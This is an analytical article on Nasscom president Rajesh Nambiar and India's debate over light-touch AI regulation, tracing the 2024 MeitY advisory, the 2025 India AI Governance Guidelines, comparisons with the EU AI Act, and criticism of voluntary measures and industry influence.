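# Rajesh Nambiar and the case for light-touch AI regulation in India

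## Before November 2024: Nambiar, Nasscom and India's first attempts at AI rules

Rajesh Nambiar is the president of Nasscom (the National Association of Software and Service Companies), the trade association of India's technology industry. Under him, Nasscom has argued for light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence, in which India would rely on existing law and voluntary measures and add binding duties only where someone has shown a gap. The government largely adopted that view in guidelines of November 2025, though in 2026 it turned towards an AI law. Nasscom had set out most of the argument by November 2022, two years before Nambiar became president.

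### Nambiar and the association he leads

Nambiar trained as a statistician and made his career in large technology companies. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which Nasscom founded, outlines that career in its profile *Mr. Rajesh Nambiar*. He spent 18 years at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), where he ran the business in the eastern United States. At IBM he oversaw an $8 billion application services division and managed 90,000 people across Asia-Pacific. He then headed the Indian arms of Ciena, a maker of network equipment, and later Cognizant, an American IT services company, where he led 260,000 staff. His duties at Cognizant already included relations with government and policy-making bodies, according to Deccan Chronicle's May 2022 interview *Pandemic accelerated global digitization*.

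Nambiar has held both of Nasscom's top posts, chairperson and president. The chairperson is elected from a member company and keeps their job there. Nambiar became chairperson in September 2023 (Nasscom, 2023) and continued to run Cognizant India. The president works for the association full time and speaks for it day to day. The job also includes working with governments on policy, according to ISB's *Debjani Ghosh*, a profile of Nambiar's predecessor. A search committee chose Nambiar as president in 2024, and he resigned from Cognizant to take the post.

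Accounts of when Nambiar became Nasscom's president differ by a month. Cognizant (2024) announced that he would leave at the end of September to take the post, and DSCI dates his presidency from October. But Electronics Buzz's *Rajesh Nambiar Appointed as nasscom President Designate* carried Nasscom's own announcement that he would succeed Ghosh when her term ended in November 2024. He probably arrived in October as president designate and took over in November.

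Nasscom has more than 3,000 member companies, from start-ups to multinationals, including the "global capability centres" in which foreign companies run their own technology work from India. In a February 2026 interview, Investment Reports' *Rajesh Nambiar* (2026), Nambiar described the association as a bridge between industry and government that pushes no single company's agenda. That is a fair description of the aim, but its members' interests differ, since compliance costs that a multinational can easily absorb can put a start-up out of business.

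Nasscom routinely files written comments on draft rules, holds round tables and briefs officials in private. Its *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2024) records a closed-door workshop on 27 February 2024, where industry experts explained how to detect malicious AI-made media. Officials came from the telecoms department, the office of the government's principal scientific adviser and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy. Nasscom is also MeitY's partner, and the two helped to set up INDIAai, the national AI portal, as MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) notes. Because Nasscom both lobbies MeitY and runs projects with it, agreement between them is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it would be if they had no such ties.

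### The regulatory options

A horizontal AI law is one binding law that covers AI in every sector. Sector-specific rules come from the regulator of one field and bind only the firms it supervises. A central bank, for example, would write the rules for AI in lending. Voluntary guidelines, usually issued by a government or an industry body, recommend good conduct, and nobody can fine a firm for ignoring them. In self-regulation, firms choose to adopt such standards through public commitments, self-certification or their own impact assessments, also without legal penalties. A country can use several of these approaches at once. Light-touch regulation combines them by relying first on existing law and voluntary measures, then adding narrow binding rules where those fail.

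In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) compared three approaches. Self-regulation draws on industry's expertise and adapts quickly, but it lacks accountability and enforcement. Binding rules provide both, but they risk delays, and officials may lack the expertise to keep them current. Co-regulation is a middle option in which the state develops or endorses standards together with industry. Many of the experts Mohanty and Sahu consulted wanted co-regulation for high-risk uses. Mohanty and Sahu advised against it until India had made it work in another sector, because the government had already rejected several such proposals from the online gaming industry and left that industry without rules.

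### The European Union's horizontal law

Both sides in India's debate over a horizontal AI law have the EU AI Act in mind as the model. The Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. The table follows the European Commission's account, with dates as of December 2026.

| Level of risk | Examples | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work; "nudification" apps | Ban | February 2025; December 2026 for nudification apps |
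| High | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Strict duties before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure and labelling | August 2026 |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters; video games | No new duties | n/a |

Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. Before selling one, a provider must assess and reduce its risks, train it on data good enough to limit discriminatory results, and build in logging so that others can trace what it did. The provider must also document the system for the authorities, give clear information to the organisation that will use it, and make sure that it allows human oversight and is accurate, robust and secure. Once the system is on the market, the provider must keep monitoring it and report serious incidents. Since August 2025,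 providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build their products, have had separate duties, including on transparency and copyright.

A firm that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, and breaches of most other duties can cost up to €15 million or 3%, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024). For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two figures.

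Under the original text, every part of the Act would have applied by August 2027. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 because, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that firms need in order to comply and the national authorities were both late, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Indian opponents of a horizontal law can fairly cite this delay. If the EU could not get standards and supervisors ready on time, a country with less regulatory capacity has cause to hesitate. But the EU simplified the duties without abandoning them, and the same amendment added the ban on nudification apps. The delay is better evidence for having standards and supervisors ready before duties apply than for having no such law.

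### India changes course, several times

In April 2023 the Indian government told Parliament that it "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Around the same time, MeitY published an outline for a Digital India Act that referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems". The act would replace the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on online services. The two positions are compatible on a narrow reading, since a chapter in a general digital law is not an AI law, but companies planning products could reasonably have seen them as contradictory. By June, MediaNama was reporting that India meant to regulate AI through the Digital India Act.

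The bill then stalled. In February 2024, a parliamentary committee urged MeitY to finish drafting it for public consultation. In November 2024, Mohanty and Sahu still described it as a proposal and found that MeitY was considering amending the IT Act because that would be quicker than passing a new law. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, had promised at a Nasscom event that a draft AI framework would be ready by June or July 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *India to Get Draft AI Regulations by Mid-2024*. When Mohanty and Sahu published their study that November, a government sub-committee had drafted a report on AI regulation but had not released it.

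MeitY changed course most sharply on 1 March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling online platforms to guard against bias and to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to users in India. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes the response as scathing. Start-ups warned that the permission requirement could put young companies out of business and favour big firms with the staff to handle compliance. It was unclear which platforms the advisory covered, how a model would count as under-tested, or what would happen to a firm that ignored it. *India's foray into regulating AI*, an analysis from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, points out that an advisory does not create binding rules under Indian law.

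On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked firms to label unreliable models for users. It kept the warnings about deepfakes. An official later suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the first version came from another agency's influence rather than from MeitY itself. They found the same division elsewhere in government. MeitY favoured a light touch, while a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official who worked on AI policy thought MeitY was doing too little about the risks.

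For supporters of light-touch regulation, the fortnight in March was useful evidence that hasty rules do harm, but it is weaker evidence against legislation. The advisory left terms undefined and its scope unclear, and it stated no consequences. A statute that had gone through consultation and Parliament would have been more likely to avoid all these faults.

### The position Nambiar inherited

*NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022), submitted that November, is Nasscom's fullest early statement of its case. The regulator had asked how to define AI. Nasscom and DSCI replied that a law should define the application it governs rather than AI in general, because a self-driving car and a surgical robot have little in common that is useful to a regulator. A road safety rule should reward safe driving and penalise harm, whatever software the car uses.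 They criticised the draft EU AI Act because its general definition of AI clarified little and it relied instead on a list of specific applications in its annexes.

They proposed that India first pass a personal data protection law, which might by itself deal with many harms to consumers. India should then identify high-risk uses, check which of them existing law already covers, and only then write new rules for the remaining gaps. They thought self-regulation or co-regulation could provide part of the oversight, and that a new AI regulator would be premature.

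Two points in the submission suggest that the industry wanted more than to be left alone. Nasscom and DSCI asked for a single framework for assessing risk in every sector, which is close to the first step of the European method but without the binding duties that follow. The rest of their argument also depended on a data protection law. Parliament passed one in August 2023, but in early 2024 MeitY had yet to write the rules under it, so that condition was not yet met.

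The submission rested in part on the claim that developers build AI for specific tasks and not as "general-purpose" systems. ChatGPT appeared within weeks and made that claim look outdated. A model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions has no single application for a law to define, and the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for such models. The objection to a broad legal definition still holds, but the advice to regulate only the application does not settle who is responsible for the underlying model.

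Nasscom released voluntary guidelines for generative AI in June 2023. They address researchers, developers and users, and list misinformation, infringement of intellectual property and loss of privacy among the harms to avoid. The recommended measures include ethical reviews, checks for bias, monitoring after release and public accountability. Ashish Aggarwal, Nasscom's head of public policy, told Lele in *Firms coming forward to understand generative AI guidelines* that they were the first industry-led attempt at common standards. Frontline reported that they were not an operational manual. The technologist Anivar A. Aravind welcomed them but told the magazine that the rollout needed more attention because India's data sets are limited and the potential for bias is higher. MediaNama asked how firms would implement them, if at all. The persistent weakness of self-regulation is that, without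 audits or published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a firm follows the guidelines.

Debjani Ghosh, Nasscom's president from April 2018, put the case more bluntly in February 2024, two weeks before the March advisory. She told an audience in New Delhi that the best way to distract the government was to get it focused on regulation, which would take it years to work out. CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024) reported that she was more worried about slow adoption and cited an IBM finding that fewer than 35% of companies worldwide used AI effectively. "None of us know what to regulate, because AI is changing on us," she said. But she also wanted a governance framework, and she wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, to become mainstream. She objected to rules meant to last for decades, and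 that objection supports short-lived, frequently revised rules at least as well as it supports having no new law.

Many others shared Nasscom's opposition to a horizontal AI law in 2024. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a standalone AI law, and most of the activists, scholars and lawyers they consulted agreed that India should not adopt a comprehensive one yet. They disagreed about what India should do instead. One scholar dismissed the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a "convenient oversimplification" that suits incumbent companies, and several experts wanted new legal rights for people affected by AI systems. Some industry executives said that recent efforts to adopt generative AI guidelines had failed because the texts were too broad and prescriptive.

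Nambiar is not known to have commented publicly on AI rules, the Digital India Act or the EU AI Act while he was at Cognizant or as chairperson. His stated agenda as president was talent, growth, and investment in research and intellectual property. In an early interview as president, with the journalist Ethiraj in *India's Tech Future*, he talked at length about American visas, start-up funding, chips and jobs. Responsible AI came up once, as something companies were beginning to discuss.

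## November 2024 to December 2025: Nasscom's argument and the guidelines that adopted it

Nambiar had led Nasscom for about two months when MeitY published a draft report on AI governance for public comment, on 6 January 2025. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a committee to review them, and on 5 November it published the result, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues. The guidelines are not binding and follow Nasscom's argument closely.

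Nasscom posted its response to the draft on 4 March 2025. It complained that the draft was out of date because the sub-committee behind it had apparently finished in early 2024. In its newsletter that month, Nasscom (2025) said it wanted policy that helps innovation and growth while reducing "real and observable harms". It advised against prescriptive frameworks and asked the government to prioritise AI models designed for Indian uses.

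DSCI, the data security body that Nasscom founded, sent its own response and was more willing than Nasscom to accept strict rules. DSCI's *Summary* recommends "stricter oversight on high-risk AI applications" and cites the EU AI Act as an example. The two responses are compatible if sector regulators provide the stricter oversight. But DSCI started from the level of risk and Nasscom from evidence of harm, so DSCI's approach would cover a dangerous system that has not yet hurt anyone, while Nasscom's might not.

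### The argument, step by step

Nasscom's argument begins with what a law should regulate. Nasscom and DSCI had advised in their 2022 submission to the telecoms regulator that the application or product should be defined, rather than "AI". The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group based at Georgia Tech, took a similar view in its comments on the draft. It argued that "AI" is machine learning, which products such as spam filters have used for 30 years, and that many of the worries about it apply to digital technology in general.

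If the law regulates uses of AI, existing statutes already cover many of them. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not software is used to commit it. Nasscom therefore argues for applying existing statutes. At an Economic Times event in April 2025, Ashish Aggarwal, Nasscom's head of public policy, said that developers and deployers should comply with the laws that already protect users. He also suggested identifying the uses for which "existing laws or enforcement mechanisms may be insufficient", in the words of a Nasscom newsletter (2025). Where only enforcement is weak, the remedy is more inspectors, which a new statute would not supply.

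Where the law does fall short, Nasscom wants narrow amendments. *Gen AI in India* (2025), a post on Nasscom's community site, summarises a more exact test proposed by the law firm Trilegal. Under this test, officials would first check whether existing law covers a harm. If it does but its meaning is unclear, they would issue guidance or subordinate rules, and they would consider amending the law only if both fail. Existing law covers impersonation and defamation, but copyright infringement in AI training may need an amendment. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent Nasscom's views, but Nasscom recommends the same order of steps.

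Sector regulators, who know their own fields, would keep handling enforcement, and would learn from recorded incidents rather than write rules for hypothetical harms. Nasscom does not rule out a horizontal law, but in November 2025 it said the government should finish the earlier steps "before considering any new horizontal law". The argument therefore depends on somebody doing that earlier work, and a government that puts off an AI law without looking for the gaps has adopted only the easier part of Nasscom's proposal.

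### What the Guidelines contain

The committee took its seven principles from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. "Innovation over restraint", which sounds the most favourable to industry, applies only when "all other things" are equal, so it gives little help when an innovation carries a serious risk.

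The recommendations fall under six pillars.

| Pillar | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Wider access to data and subsidised computing power; AI built into India's public digital systems, such as those for identity and payments |
| Capacity building | Training for officials, police and the public |
| Policy and regulation | A review of existing laws; targeted amendments; regulatory sandboxes |
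| Risk mitigation | A risk framework for India; an incident database; voluntary measures |
| Accountability | Graded liability; complaint channels; transparency reports; enforcement of existing law |
| Institutions | A coordinating group; an expert committee; a well-funded AI Safety Institute |

The coordinating body is the AI Governance Group, a small permanent group of ministries and regulators under the government's principal scientific adviser. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief it on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. The guidelines left the power to punish firms with the sector regulators, so the Reserve Bank, for example, would remain responsible for finance.

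The incident database would collect reports of harm from companies, public bodies and individuals, and regulators could run local databases that feed into it. Companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Each organisation deploying AI would have to run a separate complaints system for people who want a remedy.

Voluntary measures include codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. The committee thought a low-risk product might need only transparency reports and a way to complain, while one used in health or finance might need more. As the industry matures, regulators could make some measures compulsory.

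Under graded liability, a firm's legal responsibility would depend on its role, the level of risk and the care it took. If a developer tested a diagnostic tool and warned of its limits, for instance, a hospital that ignored the warning would bear more of the blame. The committee did not work out the rules, but it listed "clear liability regimes" among the short-term tasks. The IT Act protects online intermediaries from liability for what other people post, as long as the intermediaries do not modify it. The committee thought this protection would not cover many AI systems that generate or alter content.

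The committee found that existing law could deal with many of the risks. For example, the IT Act and the criminal code already cover deepfakes that impersonate people. The committee also saw a possible gap in the law against sex selection, which it said needs a review because someone could use AI that reads medical scans to learn the sex of a foetus. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", and it based that conclusion on its current assessment of the risks. Its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks.

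### How Nasscom and Nambiar responded

Nasscom welcomed the Guidelines on 7 November. It called the statement that no separate law is needed "a near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). Nasscom's version of the sentence kept "at this stage" but left out the reference to the current assessment of risks. The omitted reference makes the conclusion depend on evidence, so a different assessment of risks could change it.

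Nasscom also claimed credit. It said that the Guidelines put into practice a model that "the industry, led by Nasscom, has consistently proposed", as The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025) reported. It described the remaining differences as "matters of implementation rather than philosophy", and The Mainstream's *Nasscom says India’s AI guidelines focus on coordination, not control* (2025) lists what it still wanted:

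- a single reporting interface for privacy, cybersecurity and AI safety
- clear routes for firms to show that they meet their voluntary commitments
- a detailed plan for sandboxes and for building safety tools

All three requests would require more work from the government. The one about voluntary commitments is the most useful to outsiders because it could fix the main weakness of Nasscom's own 2023 generative AI guidelines, which gave nobody a way to check whether a firm followed them.

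The press reports attribute these statements to Nasscom and do not quote Nambiar. His own comments on regulation in this period were much milder. In a 2025 interview, *The Inflection Point for Indian Tech*, MIT Sloan Management Review India asked him what regulatory and security challenges companies face as they adopt AI. He advised large companies to standardise their data and manage risks, and small ones to start with a few high-impact uses and "understand data regulations", but he did not ask lawmakers for anything.

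Nambiar did complain about regulation elsewhere in the interview, when the magazine asked how India could overtake China and the United States in AI. He wanted the government to clear regulatory bottlenecks and singled out biotech and aerospace, where he said "innovation can't wait for policy to catch up". The remark is poor evidence that he opposed an AI law, because both of those industries already have heavy licensing and safety rules of their own.

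### Voluntary measures without penalties

The lawyer Pawan Duggal told Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, that there are "no legal consequences" for ignoring the Guidelines, and he called for a dedicated AI law. Tech Policy Press had earlier warned that the draft's reliance on voluntary commitments might dilute its recommendations, and Access Now (2025), a digital rights organisation, had wanted transparency commitments to be mandatory for government bodies. The case for that is strong, because citizens who distrust a welfare agency's software cannot choose a different agency.

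Supporters can reply that a voluntary code adds to the law and does not replace it. A company that signs nothing must still obey the IT Act, consumer law and the criminal code. The government can also make narrow binding rules without an AI law, and these can be demanding. Krishnan reported that by November 2025 the government had proposed changes to the IT rules that would require visible labels to cover at least 10% of the display area of AI-generated images and video.

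But the reply depends on how good the existing law is. The committee relied on the data protection act of 2023 to govern the use of personal data in training, and that act was not yet in force when the committee wrote the Guidelines. The Internet Governance Project argued that contracts could settle many questions of liability. Contracts can do this between a developer and its customers, but not for a woman whose face appears in a deepfake, because she has no contract with either of them.

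Whether firms will keep voluntary commitments is a separate question. Amlan Mohanty, who sat on the drafting committee, examined it in a 2025 paper for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, based on interviews with more than a dozen experts. He supports self-regulation but thinks it needs several things to work:

- a classification of uses by risk
- close government involvement
- incentives to take part
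- "meaningful pressure" to comply
- institutions with technical expertise

Civil society groups told him that self-regulation was self-serving and unlikely to change harmful behaviour unless binding rules accompanied it. Some executives said they would take part only if the commitments were voluntary and unenforceable. The prevailing view in industry, however, was that high-risk uses might need additional rules.

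The Guidelines only partly meet Mohanty's conditions. They provide for institutions and government involvement, but the risk classification was still to come. They list the same six ways of holding firms to account that he had proposed, including transparency reports, peer monitoring and parliamentary hearings. They are weakest on incentives. Mohanty considered financial incentives arguably the most important, and his first example was to write voluntary commitments into government contracts. The committee's examples were access to sandboxes, technical help, venture capital for responsible firms, and public recognition, which would probably persuade fewer companies than a government contract.

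Nasscom has a record of getting its members to act together. In 2009, an accounting fraud at Satyam, a large IT services company, threatened foreign clients' trust in the Indian industry. In a business school case, *Industry self-regulation for sustaining the commons*, Jayakumar and Kallapur (2024) describe how Nasscom helped save the company by persuading competitors not to poach its clients or employees. They argue that nobody else, including the government, could have done this.

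The episode is good evidence of Nasscom's authority over its members, but AI harms pose a harder problem. Every Indian IT company stood to lose if clients stopped trusting the industry, and Satyam would soon have noticed a rival taking its staff. A biased hiring tool hurts job applicants, who are not Nasscom members, and other companies may never find out. Nasscom also stepped in after the fraud had come to light and limited the damage to the industry, which is easier than preventing the misconduct.

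### Waiting for incidents

If regulators act only on recorded incidents, they cannot protect the first people harmed. *Gen AI in India* asks whether accountability after the fact is feasible when disinformation or defamation "spreads instantly". Some harms are also hard to record. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, warned in its comments on the draft that poor Indian data could lead to harm and bias. An applicant rejected by a biased system usually sees only the rejection, because detecting the bias requires comparing thousands of decisions, which no single applicant can do.

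Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told Krishnan that the committee took a "narrow view on AI risks". She said that the Guidelines did not discuss job losses, psychological and environmental harms, or market concentration. This is partly wrong, because the committee listed market concentration among its systemic risks, discussed harm to children's mental development and encouraged smaller models that use fewer resources. Her criticism is stronger on jobs, which appear in the plans for risk mainly as a subject for the AI Safety Institute to research.

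The best argument for waiting is that rules written in advance often fail. MeitY's advisory of March 2024, which tried to stop "unreliable" models before they did harm, lasted two weeks. But the committee supported earlier action than Nasscom's summary suggests. It told regulators to prioritise real and present harm "or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", so they can act before someone dies. It also recommended human oversight, audit trails and regular testing in critical sectors to prevent people from losing control of AI systems.

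The timetable is harder to defend. The committee put the review of legal gaps in the short term and the working incident database in the medium term, so officials would have to look for gaps before they had most of the evidence. Reporting would also be voluntary, so an empty database would not prove that AI was safe. The promise of no penalties should encourage some companies to come forward, but a firm that fears bad publicity or a lawsuit could still keep quiet. DSCI had recommended hiding the identity of reporting organisations from the public for this reason. That may bring in more reports, but it would also make it harder for customers to avoid a company with a bad record.

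Waiting to regulate makes sense for small, reversible harms, such as a shopping assistant recommending the wrong size, but much less sense for irreversible ones. Mohanty himself made an exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which he thought would probably need binding rules. He saw no need yet to regulate for superintelligence, because he considered the risks unclear and found no tangible evidence of harm. But there would also be no tangible evidence of harm from an AI-assisted biological attack until one happened. The scale of the possible damage justifies his exception, and that reasoning could extend to other risks.

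### Gaps between regulators

Sector regulators can act only within their sectors. The committee's example of AI discrimination is a decision about someone's future employment based on inaccurate data. But the committee leaves the labour ministry out of both its proposed membership of the AI Governance Group and its longer list of institutions that would carry out the framework. Both lists are illustrative, so the government could add the ministry. Still, the omission shows how easily a common use of AI can end up without the kind of obvious regulator that a bank's use of AI has.

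DSCI had recognised the problem in a summary of an earlier joint submission with Nasscom, which said that AI governance needed coordinated efforts "rather than isolated sector-specific initiatives". The committee's answer is the AI Governance Group, which could notice that nobody supervises hiring software and ask a ministry to take charge. But it could not give that ministry new legal powers. That would take an amendment or a new law. A horizontal law would set the same minimum duties for every sector, which is the strongest practical reason to want one.

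### Who wrote the rules

While the draft was open for comment, law academics Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Comments Submitted on the ‘Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development’* of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to supervise it. They also warned against favouring big technology companies and wanted independent oversight.

The membership lists give them some support. Debjani Ghosh, Nambiar's predecessor at Nasscom, belonged to both the sub-committee that wrote the draft and the committee that wrote the Guidelines. She was at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, by the time she served on the second. But if Nasscom was right that the sub-committee finished its report in early 2024, she worked on the draft while still Nasscom's president. Mohanty used to run public policy for Google in India, and he disclosed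 in his paper that he consults for organisations that could benefit from its findings. Rahul Matthan is a partner at Trilegal, the firm that proposed the three-part test for new law. Nobody on the final committee was listed as representing a consumer or digital rights group.

The drafting process can reasonably be defended. People who understand AI well enough to write rules for it have often worked in the industry, and this committee had an academic as chairman and several officials as members. Critics could comment on the draft, and Access Now had attended a MeitY round table on AI safety in October 2024. The final text also includes things a lobby would be unlikely to request, such as mandatory complaint systems and the view that many generative AI products fall outside the IT Act's protection from liability. Outright capture would probably have produced a document friendlier to industry.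 Still, Nasscom's president had helped to write the draft, so Nasscom's later praise for the Guidelines is weak evidence of their quality.

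## January to March 2026: what Nambiar said about responsibility and regulation

Less than three months after Nasscom welcomed the Guidelines, Nambiar spoke favourably of regulation at the Responsible Intelligence Confluence, Nasscom's conference on responsible AI. This is his most direct known remark on the subject. Padmanabhan (2026) reported the speech in *AI is now a foundation of governance and growth*, published by Business Today on 22 January.

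### The January speech

Nambiar said that governments already deliver services with AI, that companies run on it, and that both are deploying systems that learn, decide, persuade people and act on a scale too large for human judgement. He concluded that responsibility now matters more than scale.

Nambiar said that without responsibility, bias becomes "really invisible", nobody can explain or trace decisions, errors become systemic, and "most of all, accountability becomes unclear". He gave the examples of deepfakes blurring the line between reality and fabrication, and automated systems making life-altering decisions with "very little transparency or recourse if something goes wrong".

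Nambiar called trust almost "the currency of adoption". He said nobody can assume it in an AI system and that it "must be engineered by design". A bank following this advice might test its credit-scoring model for bias before launch, record the data behind each decision and let staff reverse decisions.

That kind of work costs money, and Nambiar addressed the worry that it holds companies back. "Some people say regulation will kill innovation," he said, and added, "But actually, it will enable it even better." Padmanabhan's article is the only known report of those words and is not a full transcript, so their exact context is uncertain.

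### Two readings of the remark

Taken literally, "it" means regulation, and Nambiar was saying that binding rules help companies innovate. Rules can have that effect. Suppose two firms sell software that screens job applicants. One pays to test its product for bias, while the other doesn't and charges less. Employers cannot see the difference, so the careful firm loses sales and cautious employers buy from neither. A rule requiring both firms to test would end the careless firm's price advantage and give employers a reason to trust the software.

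A survey that Nasscom released at the conference gives this reading some support. Analytics India Magazine reported that 20% of respondents named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to responsible AI, and that it was a key concern for large companies and start-ups. Clear rules would help these companies, but 43% of respondents named a lack of high-quality data, which rules cannot fix. Small and medium-sized firms ranked the cost of implementation as their second-biggest challenge, and binding duties could raise that cost.

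The other reading is that "it" means responsible AI, which firms adopt by choice. Just before the remark, Nambiar said that responsible AI does not "break innovation", and Padmanabhan presents the whole passage as a defence of responsible AI. Designing trust into a product is a job for engineers. Nambiar also wanted responsible AI to move "from principles to production", which is a request to companies. As reported, he named no statute, regulator or penalty.

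Nasscom took up the same theme in June in a closed-door consultation with a project of the UN human rights office. According to IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026), the participants discussed how to apply principles when deciding whether and how to deploy AI. In its statement, Nasscom called for "practical implementation".

Nambiar probably meant responsible practice, since a trade association president who had decided to support new binding rules would most likely have said which ones. But the harms he listed make a better case for regulation than for voluntary practice. A company that voluntarily sets up an appeals process can also close it or reject every appeal, so people have reliable recourse against an unwilling company only if a court or regulator can compel it to act.

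Both readings fit Nasscom's preference for no new horizontal law, because Nasscom objects to a single law for every sector and not to all legal duties. In November it had praised the Guidelines for improving coordination without creating "an over-centralised regulator", The Week reported. That position allows for voluntary practice and for narrow binding rules. For example, the Reserve Bank could require lenders to explain refusals, and in February the government made binding rules on deepfakes without passing an AI law.

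Nasscom also supports some forms of regulation as an aid to innovation. It had scheduled an event on regulatory sandboxes for 20 January with the Future of Privacy Forum, which said in its announcement, *Building Safe Spaces for AI Impact*, that the event would discuss "innovation-first AI governance". But a company could support sandboxes, which cover products still being tested, and oppose strict duties on finished products.

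On the literal reading, however, regulation can enable innovation, so the fear of slowing innovation is not enough to reject a horizontal law. Nasscom would have to rely on its other objections, such as the difficulty of defining AI and the reach of existing statutes. Those are stronger anyway, because officials can check them against the text of the law.

Nambiar is not known to have commented directly on self-regulation, the EU AI Act or a horizontal AI law. Nasscom prefers no new horizontal law, and that position can be attributed to him only in his role as its president. Nasscom's written statements are not his own words, although it is reasonable to expect him to defend its policy.

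### Harms that already exist

Nasscom wants rules to follow "real and observable harms". Nambiar said deepfakes were already deceiving people and automated systems were making life-altering decisions without recourse. If he was right, the government did not need to wait before looking for gaps in the law.

Nasscom could reply that Nambiar's speech was not meant to document specific incidents. The published account of it includes no case, company or number. Nasscom's approach also calls for checking existing law first when a harm is observed, and the committee behind the Guidelines had found that existing law already covers deepfakes that impersonate people. This reply is weaker for automated decisions, because if nobody can trace how a system reached a decision, the person harmed will struggle to prove a breach of any law, existing or new.

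In Nasscom's survey, the risk that respondents had experienced most often was hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact, at 56%. Privacy violations followed at 36%, a lack of explainability at 35% and unintended bias or discrimination at 29%. These figures show that companies were meeting real problems, but they do not measure how serious the problems were or how many people they hurt.

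The low figure for bias is also hard to interpret. An employee can catch a hallucination by looking up an invented court case, but a company that never compares its decisions across groups of people will find no bias to report. An incident database would undercount bias for the same reason. This weakens the case for waiting until incidents accumulate before regulating, at least for systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. Requiring companies to test such systems for bias would produce the evidence that Nasscom wants regulators to have.

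### Who answers for an automated decision

At the India AI Impact Summit, which the government hosted in New Delhi in February, speakers on a panel about responsible AI noted that AI systems increasingly influence access to credit, Voice&Data reported. Recourse matters in these decisions because an applicant rejected by a bank needs to know why and needs a person with the authority to reconsider.

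Nambiar came closest to answering this concern in an April interview with Padmanabhan (2026), *AI is now the 'foundational operating system'*. He described IT services teams in which AI carries out "clearly defined, rule-based workflows" and built-in human oversight ensures accountability and quality. He also expected companies to hire people to lead AI ethics and governance, and specialists to test AI for safety in health, finance and manufacturing.

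Oversight of this kind makes the IT company answerable to the bank that pays it. An applicant the bank rejects doesn't benefit unless the bank gives them an explanation or a right of appeal. This oversight is also hard to reconcile with Nambiar's warning in January that AI acts on a scale human judgement cannot cope with. Human oversight is still worth having because staff can check samples of routine work and catch many errors, but a reviewer with only seconds for each case will tend to approve whatever the system recommends.

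### Jobs in the technology industry

Nambiar spoke far more about jobs than about law in these months. In an interview that Investment Reports published on 2 February, he called Nasscom a bridge between industry and government and said AI was redefining jobs, not replacing them. He wanted companies to balance productivity with a stable workforce, with help from "playbooks, policy dialogues, and shared frameworks". All of these are voluntary, and he did not mention an AI law. The interview probably took place in 2025, since the interviewer spoke of 2026 as still to come.

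By mid-February, investors had sold shares in Indian IT companies, partly because they feared tools such as Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can carry out whole office workflows. Nambiar told the Economic Times that fears that such tools would eliminate technology services were "strongly wrong", according to *‘Concerns wrong’*, a repost by Visit in Rajasthan. He argued that large companies have complex systems and regulatory requirements, so they will still need IT firms.

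He made a similar case to Business Standard. Vision IAS's *AI can't copy deep enterprise context* (2026) summarizes that interview, including his comparison of AI with the large business-software packages of an earlier era. Those packages increased demand for firms that could install and connect them, although people had expected the software to make service companies redundant. He also said that data governance remains a massive task requiring human expertise. Nasscom's members therefore have a commercial interest in some regulation, because they can sell compliance work to clients who must comply.

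Nambiar made no known public remarks at the summit. Rediff's *AI provides huge opportunities to Indian firms; won't hurt business* (2026) reported that Ankit Bose, Nasscom's head of AI, said there that jobs in India would change rather than disappear. Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of the IT company HCL Technologies, disagreed. He said Indian IT companies would put profit first and anyone who expected them to create employment "must be dreaming", according to IANS's *Indian IT firms to remain focused on profits rather than jobs* (2026).

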